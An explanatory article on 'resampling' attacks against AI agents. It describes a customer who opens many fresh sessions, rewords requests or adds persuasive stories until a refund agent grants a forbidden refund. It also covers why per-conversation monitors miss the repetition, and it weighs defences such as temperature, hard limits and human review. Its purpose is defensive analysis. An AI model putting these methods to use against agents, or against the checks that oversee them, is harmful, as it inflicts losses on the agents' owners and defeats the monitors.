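# Resampling an AI agent until it accepts a bad deal

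## Asking the same AI agent again until it says yes

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. It can look up an order, issue a credit or accept an offer, often without a person checking the decision first. People already use language models to negotiate for them and to advise them on saving and investing (Buchanan and Foster, 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*).

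Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an AI agent can refuse a request in one conversation and grant the identical request in the next. Anyone who can ask as often as they like can exploit this by resampling, which means putting the same offer to the agent in several separate sessions and acting only on the answer they prefer. The exploiter is the counterparty who does this, and the owner is the person or company for whom the agent decides and who bears the loss.

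### From a prompt to a choice

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the example of a customer-support agent that handles refunds. The model processes all its input (the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message) and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In their simplified example, the agent has four possible next steps: looking up the order (score 2.5, probability 63.7%), escalating the case (1.35, 20.2%), asking a clarifying question (1.0, 14.2%) and denying the request (−1.0, 1.9%).

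The decoder, the part of the software that picks each token, can always take the most probable one, but more often it samples at random according to the probabilities. It splits the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the probabilities, generates a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose segment contains that number. With sampling, the toy agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, even though its input is the same each time. A setting called temperature makes such unlikely tokens rarer or more common. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the candidates for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Other software then reads the finished text as an action, such as a call to the tool that issues credits. One improbable token near the start can change all the text after it, and with it the business decision.

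The agent can grant a refund in many different wordings, and the probability that it grants one is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Nobody sets this probability, and the shop may not know it, but it is the number that matters to an exploiter who wants the refund. It is written as p, the probability that one attempt yields a favorable draw, meaning an answer that benefits the exploiter at the owner's expense.

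Economists describe a chooser of this kind with a random choice function (or stochastic choice function), which gives the probability of choosing each option from a given set. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, separate two reasons why choices in a dataset may look random. Different people may choose differently, or the same agent may choose differently when it meets the same problem again. An agent that samples its answers does the latter. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model expresses its decision in a single token, softmax sampling produces the same probabilities as a chooser who adds a fresh random shock to each option's score and takes the highest total. Economists have used that model of choice since the 1970s.

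Giving different answers to the same question doesn't make the agent irrational. People also answer hard questions differently on different days, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests whether models' moral choices follow a consistent order, does not treat variability alone as evidence of irrationality in people or in models. The variability becomes a problem when the other party can choose among the agent's answers.

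### A forbidden refund and four conditions

In a constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured, a customer asks a shop's agent for a $50 refund that the shop's policy forbids. The agent grants the refund in 2% of sessions (p = 0.02), and each attempt costs the customer $0.02. A customer willing to open up to fifty sessions has about a 64% chance of getting the refund and spends at most $1.

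Those sessions have to be fresh conversations, in which the agent has no record of earlier attempts. The exploit then needs four conditions to hold at once.

- The answer varies from attempt to attempt.
- Each attempt is a new draw.
- A refusal does not bind the exploiter.
- An acceptance binds the owner.

Resampling helps the customer only if the agent grants the refund in some sessions and refuses it in others. If the agent refused in every session, the customer would pay two cents per attempt and get nothing. If it granted the refund in every session, the shop would lose $50 to a bad agent at the first request, but the customer would have no reason to ask again.

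Current agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents twenty times on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but all twenty times on only 17.60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of succeeding all twenty times, at 47.53%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 46.89%. The contrast between "at least once" and "every time" goes back to *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of retail and airline service agents, which argued that a business needs its customer-service agent to succeed every time. The refund customer needs the agent to make a mistake in at least one of fifty sessions. However, these benchmarks count completed tasks, and p for a forbidden request could be far lower than the spread in their results suggests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent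 Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the refund example because some of its tasks involve customer service, such as issuing refunds and processing cancellations. It found low consistency between repeated runs of the same task in all 15 models tested.

A test that repeats each task only a few times can easily miss a p of 2%. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and score its consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of successes. The refund agent would refuse all five times in about 90% of such tests (0.98 to the fifth power) and get a perfect score of 1. Its owner could then see it as entirely steady, even though a customer could still find it worthwhile to ask fifty times.

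A hard rule outside the model removes the variation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which an AI agent runs an online business, gives each supplier a fixed reservation price, and the program that bargains for the supplier never accepts less. A buyer can't get below that price by opening more sessions. Similarly, if the shop's payment system checked the return date itself and blocked the credit, p would be zero whatever the model wrote.

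**New draws.** *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), a paper about a guessing game that teaches people how AI systems work, demonstrates this condition on its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Yes" to the question "Is it relatively small?" The user then returned to the same point in the game, with the earlier conversation intact, and asked the question again several times until the answer flipped. The model keeps no memory between calls, so its first answer did not constrain the later ones.

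If the shop's system instead stored the first answer and returned it in every later session, fifty sessions would contain only one draw, and the customer's chance would stay at 2%. Showing the agent its own history has a similar but weaker effect. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* have their past deals in their prompts, so a later negotiation does not start from the same text as an earlier one. An agent that can see twelve earlier refusals on the same order will probably refuse again, but it might read the thirteenth request as a sign of real hardship. The shop also has to recognize the customer, who can start again with no history by using a new account or a different email address.

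In an ordinary chat window, a refused customer can close the tab and ask again, having lost nothing. The shop could instead treat the agent's first decision on each order as final and ignore any later answer. A single attempt would still be worth $1 on average to the customer (2% of $50), so the rule would stop customers from increasing the shop's loss from forbidden refunds by asking repeatedly, but wouldn't eliminate that loss. It would also hurt honest customers, who sometimes ask again because they left out the receipt the first time.

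If a member of staff checks every refund against the policy before any money moves, a customer who gets the agent to say yes receives a friendly message and no refund. Rabanser and colleagues make roughly this distinction. A person who reviews an assistant's output acts as a backstop, whereas the output of an unattended customer-service agent is the final action. An agent with access to the refund tool binds the shop in practice, because the money has gone by the time anyone looks. Whether a promise alone binds the shop is a legal question. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 American Bar Association note on a British Columbia tribunal that held a company liable for information its chatbot had provided. That ruling suggests a promise would be binding, although a tribunal might well decide differently if the customer had collected 49 refusals first.

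### The same operation in a developer's hands

Developers routinely resample their own models to get better answers, using a technique called best-of-N. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, define it as drawing N responses independently from the model for one prompt, scoring each with a reward model (a function that rates responses) and returning the one with the highest score. A student who asks for a proof might see the best of sixteen attempts without knowing that the model made the others.

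The customer with the refund request does the same thing but scores the answers differently. A grant scores $50, a refusal scores zero, and the customer keeps the highest-scoring answer. Nothing scores higher than a grant, so the customer can stop at the first one. In both cases, the draws are independent and the model has no information about the other draws. The difference is that a developer selects for quality on behalf of the person who will read the answer, while an exploiter selects for their own gain at the expense of the agent's owner.

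*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of methods for training models on human judgments, warns that a larger N in best-of-N sampling can make it easier to find outputs that exploit errors in the reward model, which are bad responses that score well. Developers run into this problem by accident, but an exploiter resamples in order to find the agent's errors. The exploiter's own scoring has no errors, because the $50 either arrives or does not.

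### Why this is not persuasion

A customer can also try to persuade the agent. They might invent a stay in hospital, claim that a manager already approved the refund, or argue about the wording of the policy for twenty messages. When these tactics work, they change the model's input and so raise p within a session. Resampling gives the customer more draws at the same p. The guessing-game demonstration shows resampling without persuasion, since the answer changed even though the conversation before the question stayed the same.

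Resampling is harder to detect than persuasion. A persuasive attempt leaves a false claim in the transcript, which a filter might catch. Fifty resampled sessions each contain the same short, polite request, and none looks suspicious alone. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time will miss the repetition. Training an agent to resist pressure does not help much either, except to the extent that it also lowers p, the chance that the agent accepts a plain request.

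A customer can combine the two methods. Suppose they find a story that raises p from 2% to 20%. Five sessions with that story give about a 67% chance of a grant, slightly more than fifty sessions with the plain request. Rewording the request without changing its meaning is a borderline case, because it adds no argument but can still shift p.

### Dutch books and money pumps

Philosophers and economists studied exploitable choosers long before language models. One of their ideas that comes up often here is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how philosophers use the threat of such a loss to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A supplement to the encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives a simple example,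 in which an agent is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. The agent pays $0.51 for each of two $1 bets, one on each possibility, for a total of $1.02, and collects exactly $1.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. In the classic version, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, swaps A for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean who offers a new professor swaps among three job contracts at $20 each. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

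The refund agent fits neither pattern, because it holds no contradictory beliefs about the refund and its preferences don't cycle. It refuses 98 times in 100, which is about as clear a preference as a sampled model ever shows. Buchanan and Foster note that a counterparty could drain an owner's money through a model whose choices cycle, but the twelve models they tested on investment choices ranked the options consistently almost every time. A classic money pump would rarely have worked on those models. Resampling can work without a cycle, as long as p, the chance that the agent accepts on a given try, is above zero.

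The refund case also differs from a money pump in what the loss proves. The standard reply to a money pump is that an agent with foresight would see the whole series of trades coming and decline one of them. Gustafsson accepts that this blocks the simple version, and builds others that work against an agent who does look ahead. But he requires that the agent know the full set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The refund agent is dealing with someone who knows more than it does. Each fresh session looks to it like a single request from a single customer, and only the customer knows about the other sessions.

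## Randomness in sampling and the effect of temperature

An owner who wants to defend against resampling might first lower the agent's temperature to make it less random. This can make a rare mistake much rarer. But temperature acts on single tokens rather than whole decisions, and several of the newest models no longer let developers change it.

### What temperature does to a rare answer

Engineers call the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens logits. Before softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the decoder divides each of them by the temperature T. A token i with logit z_i then has the probability

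p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the leading token takes more of the probability, and a higher temperature narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding.

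In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a support agent with four possible next steps, the agent has a 1.9% chance of denying the request at temperature 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles all four scores, which cuts that chance to 0.08% and raises the chance of looking up the order from 63.7% to 86.9%. At temperature 2, the chance of denying the request is 7.9%.

With only two options, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((z_1 − z_2) / T), so the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the refund agent's whole decision is one token, "grant" or "refuse", and it grants the forbidden refund 2% of the time at temperature 1. The odds against a grant are 49 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they are 49 squared, or 2,401 to 1, so a grant has a probability of about 0.04%. At temperature 2 they are the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, and the probability is 12.5%.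 An attempt worth $1 on average to the customer at temperature 1 is worth about two cents at temperature 0.5, roughly what it costs to make.

The same formula works against the owner when the agent grants the refund more often than it refuses.

| Chance of a grant at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 40% | 44.9% | 30.8% | 0% |
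| 60% | 55.1% | 69.2% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts a 2% chance of a mistake to about 0.04%, but a 40% chance only to about 31%. A lower temperature therefore helps most with mistakes the model already rarely makes.

Some decoders also exclude unlikely tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nucleus sampling (or top-p), which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the four-option agent would never deny the request, because the other three steps add up to 98.1%.

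### How an early token changes the decision

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the decoder samples this passage token by token too. Even when every choice is close to certain, the small chances of departing from the most likely text add up. If the most likely token has a 99.9% probability at each of 1,000 steps, the model will follow the most likely text throughout in only about 37% of sessions. Most departures swap one harmless phrase for another, but some lead to a different argument and then to a different decision.

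This is why a decision made over many tokens doesn't follow the two-option formula. Suppose that at temperature 1 the refund agent starts its reasoning with the customer's hardship in 40% of sessions, the refund policy in 30% and the purchase date in 30%. If it grants the refund 90% of the time after the first opening and always refuses after the other two, it grants the refund in 36% of sessions.

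Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of sessions in which the agent grants the refund from 36% to about 46%, whereas the two-option formula would predict a fall to 24%. The share rises because the agent becomes more likely to start with the customer's hardship, and more likely to grant the refund when it does. At temperature zero, the agent always starts with the hardship and always grants the refund. This is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and can therefore produce a decision that the model reaches in only a minority of sessions at temperature 1.

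These numbers are invented to show that the reversal is possible. An agent that grants a refund in only 2% of sessions will probably also refuse at temperature zero, but the owner would have to run it at that setting to find out.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's runs tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs of agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is partly to be expected, because the tasks often needed only one to three tool calls.

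### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt often produces different text under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured this variation and identified its cause.

The underlying problem is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,250 rather than 1,253.4. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

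Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. For ordinary text generation, the lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the processor runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

They found that the main cause was batching. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. In a large batch, each processor core can do all the additions for its own part of the work, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. No information passes between users, but the numbers used to produce one customer's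 answer depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

Rounding differences are usually far too small to matter, unless two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

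Routing can enlarge such differences. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through the few subnetworks with the highest scores. If two subnetworks have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and the effect on the output may be much larger than the original rounding error.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

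The engineers then replaced the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers with batch-invariant versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

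LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of the fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the standard mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The slowdown averaged about 34%, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Owners can use the fix only if they run the model themselves or their provider has installed it.

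It is less clear how much the remaining variation helps an exploiter. The eight unusual Feynman texts were 0.8% of the total, not far below the refund agent's 2%, but both versions were true, since Queens is part of New York City. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy on a set of tasks moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero, but they note that final answers often vary much less than the wording around them. If the agent refuses a forbidden refund by a wide margin, rounding differences should not change its answer. For a borderline request, a customer could try at different times of day, since changes in server traffic could alter the answer as random sampling would.

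### Which models accept a temperature setting

Developers can't lower the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from a request unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set a temperature on either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but developers have to choose between controlling the temperature and letting the model reason before it acts.

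Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5. Any value other than the default produces an error on these models and on Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's developer guide says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" even on earlier models.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, accepts a temperature value for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error that would alert the developer. A shop that uses the service could therefore set the temperature to 0 in its code and wrongly believe that its agent no longer samples.

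Owners who run open-weight models on their own hardware can still choose any temperature. The default matters for other owners, and Yagubyan gives it as 1.0 for most providers.

### How much decisions vary between runs

Yagubyan's study, which used that default, examined in detail how tool-calling agents vary. It tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now at least a generation old, on 19 office tasks such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 recorded runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

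The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called. Yagubyan scored the similarity of the tool sequences in each pair of runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The average was 0.87. The arguments they passed to the tools, such as a date or a search phrase, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final written replies matched exactly.

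Differences in the tool arguments were mostly harmless in these tasks. An agent might search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next and find the same person. Differences in the choice of tools were associated with more failures. Where the tool sequences were most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. A refund agent may be more exposed to both kinds of difference, because issuing a refund depends on the choice of tool and the amount is an argument. A customer could resample for a larger refund as well as for a forbidden one.

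Vague requests also produced more variation. The overlap in arguments was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others, a statistically significant difference. Yagubyan found no significant difference between models in how consistent their arguments were. These results suggest that an owner can reduce some of the variation by writing a clearer policy, although the customer still decides how vague the request is.

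Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to accepting or refusing an offer in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and choosing an investment portfolio. In each task, the model first rated the risk and then chose one of several options, from cautious to bold. They repeated each situation 30 times, clearing the model's memory between trials, and measured how often a model made its most common choice across trials in which it had rated the risk about the same.

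| Model | Drone | Patient | Investment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 93% | 96% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 100% | 70% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 91% | 83% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 78% | 66% | 97% | 80.3% |

Some of these models are very consistent, but consistency in one task doesn't guarantee it in another. Grok 4 was the least consistent with patients and among the most consistent with investments, while Gemini 3 Pro was the reverse. An owner therefore has to test the agent on the kind of decision it will make.

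The table probably understates how much the decisions varied, because it only compares trials in which the model rated the risk similarly. The ratings sometimes varied widely for the same situation. In the drone task, Qwen3-Max always made the same choice for a given level of risk, but the standard deviation of its risk ratings was about half their average. Thirty trials are also too few to rule out a small p. An agent that departs from its usual answer 2% of the time would show no departures in about 55% of such tests.

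There is less evidence on financial advice given in words. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts from 952 American adults and used GPT-5.2's answers to simulate a lifetime of saving and investing. It found that following the advice would bring most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends, although the advice departed from the theory in some respects and differed between groups such as men and women. On repeated advice, the paper cites a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and colleagues of recommendations from individuals, professional advisors and language models, which found "substantial stochasticity" in the models' recommendations. The investment column in the table above is a more precise guide to how often a model might change its recommendation for the same portfolio, at least when choosing among a few fixed options.

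Anyone who measures this variation has to use fresh sessions. If each answer is an independent draw with probability p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 4% for the refund agent and can never exceed 50%. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), small open-weight models played simple games for ten rounds with the earlier rounds in view. Without messages between the players, the models switched their choice between rounds 63.8% of the time, which is above the limit for independent draws. Two of the four models mostly alternated between the two options, so their choices were quite predictable. An owner who tests an agent by repeating a question in one conversation may be measuring its reaction to the repetition.

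### Temperature as a remedy

Where an owner can still set the temperature, lowering it is an easy defense against rare mistakes. The refund agent that grants a forbidden refund in 2% of sessions would probably refuse every time at temperature zero, even if the customer opened fifty sessions. The exception is when two tokens are nearly tied, because rounding could then change which one the model picks.

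Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the agent tends to misread this as "until the same date next month". If a customer buys an item on January 5 and returns it on February 5, which is 31 days later, the agent might grant the refund in 60% of sessions at temperature 1 and in every session at temperature zero. A persistent customer gains little from the change, since three attempts at 60% already succeed about 94% of the time. The shop loses more to ordinary customers who ask only once, because all of them now get the refund.

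Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly against deterministic output. They say that tests at temperature zero miss rare but dangerous answers, and that once someone finds a request that works, it works reliably. The second point applies to the shop, because a customer who discovers the 31-day refund can post the request online and others can repeat it on the first try. But the same reliability helps the owner, who can find the error by testing that request once.

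Tests at temperature zero can miss an agent's rare answers, which matters most when the deployed agent runs at a different temperature. If it also runs at zero, those answers will mostly not appear for the same requests in use either. But if an owner tested an older model at zero and then moved to one with a fixed default temperature above zero, the agent's answers would again be sampled randomly, and the old test results would not show how often the new agent makes rare mistakes.

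Even a deterministic agent is only guaranteed to repeat its answer when the input is the same. A customer who gets the same refusal fifty times can change a few words and try again, and the model's most likely answer to the new wording may be different.

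## Paraphrase and formatting as further sources of variation

A customer can resample even an agent that always gives the same answer to the same request, because they can word the request in hundreds of ways and the model computes new scores for each wording. If the agent grants the refund for one wording in fifty, a customer who tries a random new wording in each session has a 2% chance each time, just as if the agent were sampling.

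The agent's answer varies with the wording or layout of an offer even when the meaning stays the same. This is effective randomness, and it comes from the customer picking wordings without knowing how the agent will respond to them, although nothing in the model's computation is random.

### Variance within and between phrasings

Let p_w be the chance that the agent grants the refund when the customer uses phrasing w. For a customer who picks phrasings at random, the overall chance p is the average of p_w. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of the decision is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

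p(1 − p) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first term is the variance due to sampling within a phrasing, and the second is the variance due to wording between phrasings. Three constructed agents with the same overall p of 2% show the difference.

| Chance of a grant | Variance within phrasings | Variance between phrasings | Customer's chance in 50 sessions with one random wording | With a new wording each time |
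|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every wording | 0.0196 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 20% for one wording in ten, otherwise 0% | 0.0160 | 0.0036 | 10% | 64% |
| 100% for one wording in fifty, otherwise 0% | 0 | 0.0196 | 2% | 64% |

Temperature directly affects only the variance within phrasings. At temperature zero, that variance disappears, apart from rounding effects. If the decision is a single token, the agents in the first two rows would then refuse every time, because a grant is never their most likely answer to any wording. The agent in the last row would not change.

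Lowering the temperature can also turn variance within phrasings into variance between them. Suppose an agent grants a borderline request 60% of the time for half of all phrasings and 40% of the time for the other half. Nearly all the variance (0.24 out of 0.25) is within phrasings. At temperature zero, the agent always grants the request for the first half and always refuses it for the second, so all the variance is between phrasings. A customer who varies the phrasing still succeeds in half of their sessions.

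To measure the two parts separately, an owner has to vary one thing at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this for survey questions by giving each model one fixed wording with ten random seeds, then 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model's temperature can't be set, the owner can repeat each wording several times, but small samples are misleading. If every wording has a 2% chance of success and is tried ten times, about 18% of the wordings will produce at least one grant. Those wordings would look weaker than the rest even though wording has no effect.

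Lorè and colleagues give a formula that makes the same split for a pair of answers. They used it for successive rounds of a game, but it also applies to two wordings. If the chance of a grant is a under one wording and b under the other, the answers differ with probability (a − b)² + a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). With chances of 0% and 20%, the answers differ 20% of the time, of which 4 percentage points come from the change of wording and 16 from sampling.

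The relative effects of the prompt and sampling depend heavily on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) attributed 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt and 11% to sampling. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and sampling for 34%. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. Creative tasks are very different from refund decisions, and the study's prompts may have differed in more than wording, so these figures don't show how much of a refund agent's variance would come from each source.

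### Layout and paraphrase in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout alone affects a model's accuracy. They wrote a grammar that generates layouts differing only in details such as capital letters, spaces, line breaks, separators and the numbering of options. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches these layouts for the ones that give a model its highest and lowest accuracy on a task.

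With ten random prompt layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Across 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

These effects were hard to predict. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues also made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in about a third of cases, the same as would be expected by chance. Someone looking for a layout that works therefore can't expect to find it by gradually improving one that almost does. They have to try layouts more or less blindly, much like repeatedly sampling answers from a model.

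A customer, however, can change less of the prompt than these researchers could. The experiments changed the whole template, including the labels around the worked examples that the model had to follow. A shop's owner writes the instructions, so the customer controls only their own message.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied paraphrases of instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks. They used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 of the tasks, and the choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of those 25. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

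Human reviewers rejected about 10% of the paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another. Without such a review, researchers may mistake some changes of meaning for sensitivity to wording.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in those studies are now several generations old. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of changes to the text of the questions and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind.

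| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning. In a separate test, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.8 points, and still by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step. Some open-weight models were much more fragile. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 21.6 points when extra characters surrounded the prompt.

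They also divided the variance in correctness between the difficulty of the questions and the changes to the text. The changes accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the two commercial models and roughly half in most of the open-weight ones. These shares are upper limits because each version of a question ran only once. When a model samples its answers, some of the variance attributed to the changes comes from differences between runs of the same text.

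Rabanser and colleagues tested paraphrase on tasks closer to the refund example. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task and divided an agent's accuracy on those versions by its accuracy on the original. The 15 models differed substantially in their sensitivity to paraphrase, although the newest were generally somewhat better. Most agents coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, so they differed more in how they handled paraphrase than in how they handled technical faults.

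A ratio of averages can hide changes that an exploiter could use, though. If a new wording turns five successes into failures and five failures into successes, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect score, but an exploiter would keep only the changes that favor them. The drops in the table above are also differences between averages, so they don't show how often a typo or a paraphrase would turn a refusal into a grant.

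### The order of options

A refund request usually contains a single proposal, but a shopping agent chooses from a list, and someone has to decide the order. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to measure how much that order matters. The store displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages with the products in random positions and random changes to prices, ratings, review counts and badges. This randomization let them estimate the effect of position separately from the appeal of the product.

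All three models tested favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. It would choose the same product about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row.

To express the effect in money, the researchers estimated how much a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could raise the price without losing sales. The price could roughly double for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and rise by about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

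Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a web page, so it doesn't depend on how they read images. But when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

The effect of position, unlike that of layout, is fairly predictable for a given model. A seller who controls the page and knows that an agent favors the top row can place an overpriced product there and may succeed on the first try. Resampling is more useful to a seller who doesn't know which order works, or who faces an agent whose choices vary even when the order is fixed.

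### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity is real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from how researchers score answers. Many studies look for an exact string in the model's reply or compare the probabilities the model assigns to a few fixed answers. If a new prompt leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a rigid scorer may mark a correct answer as wrong.

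One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

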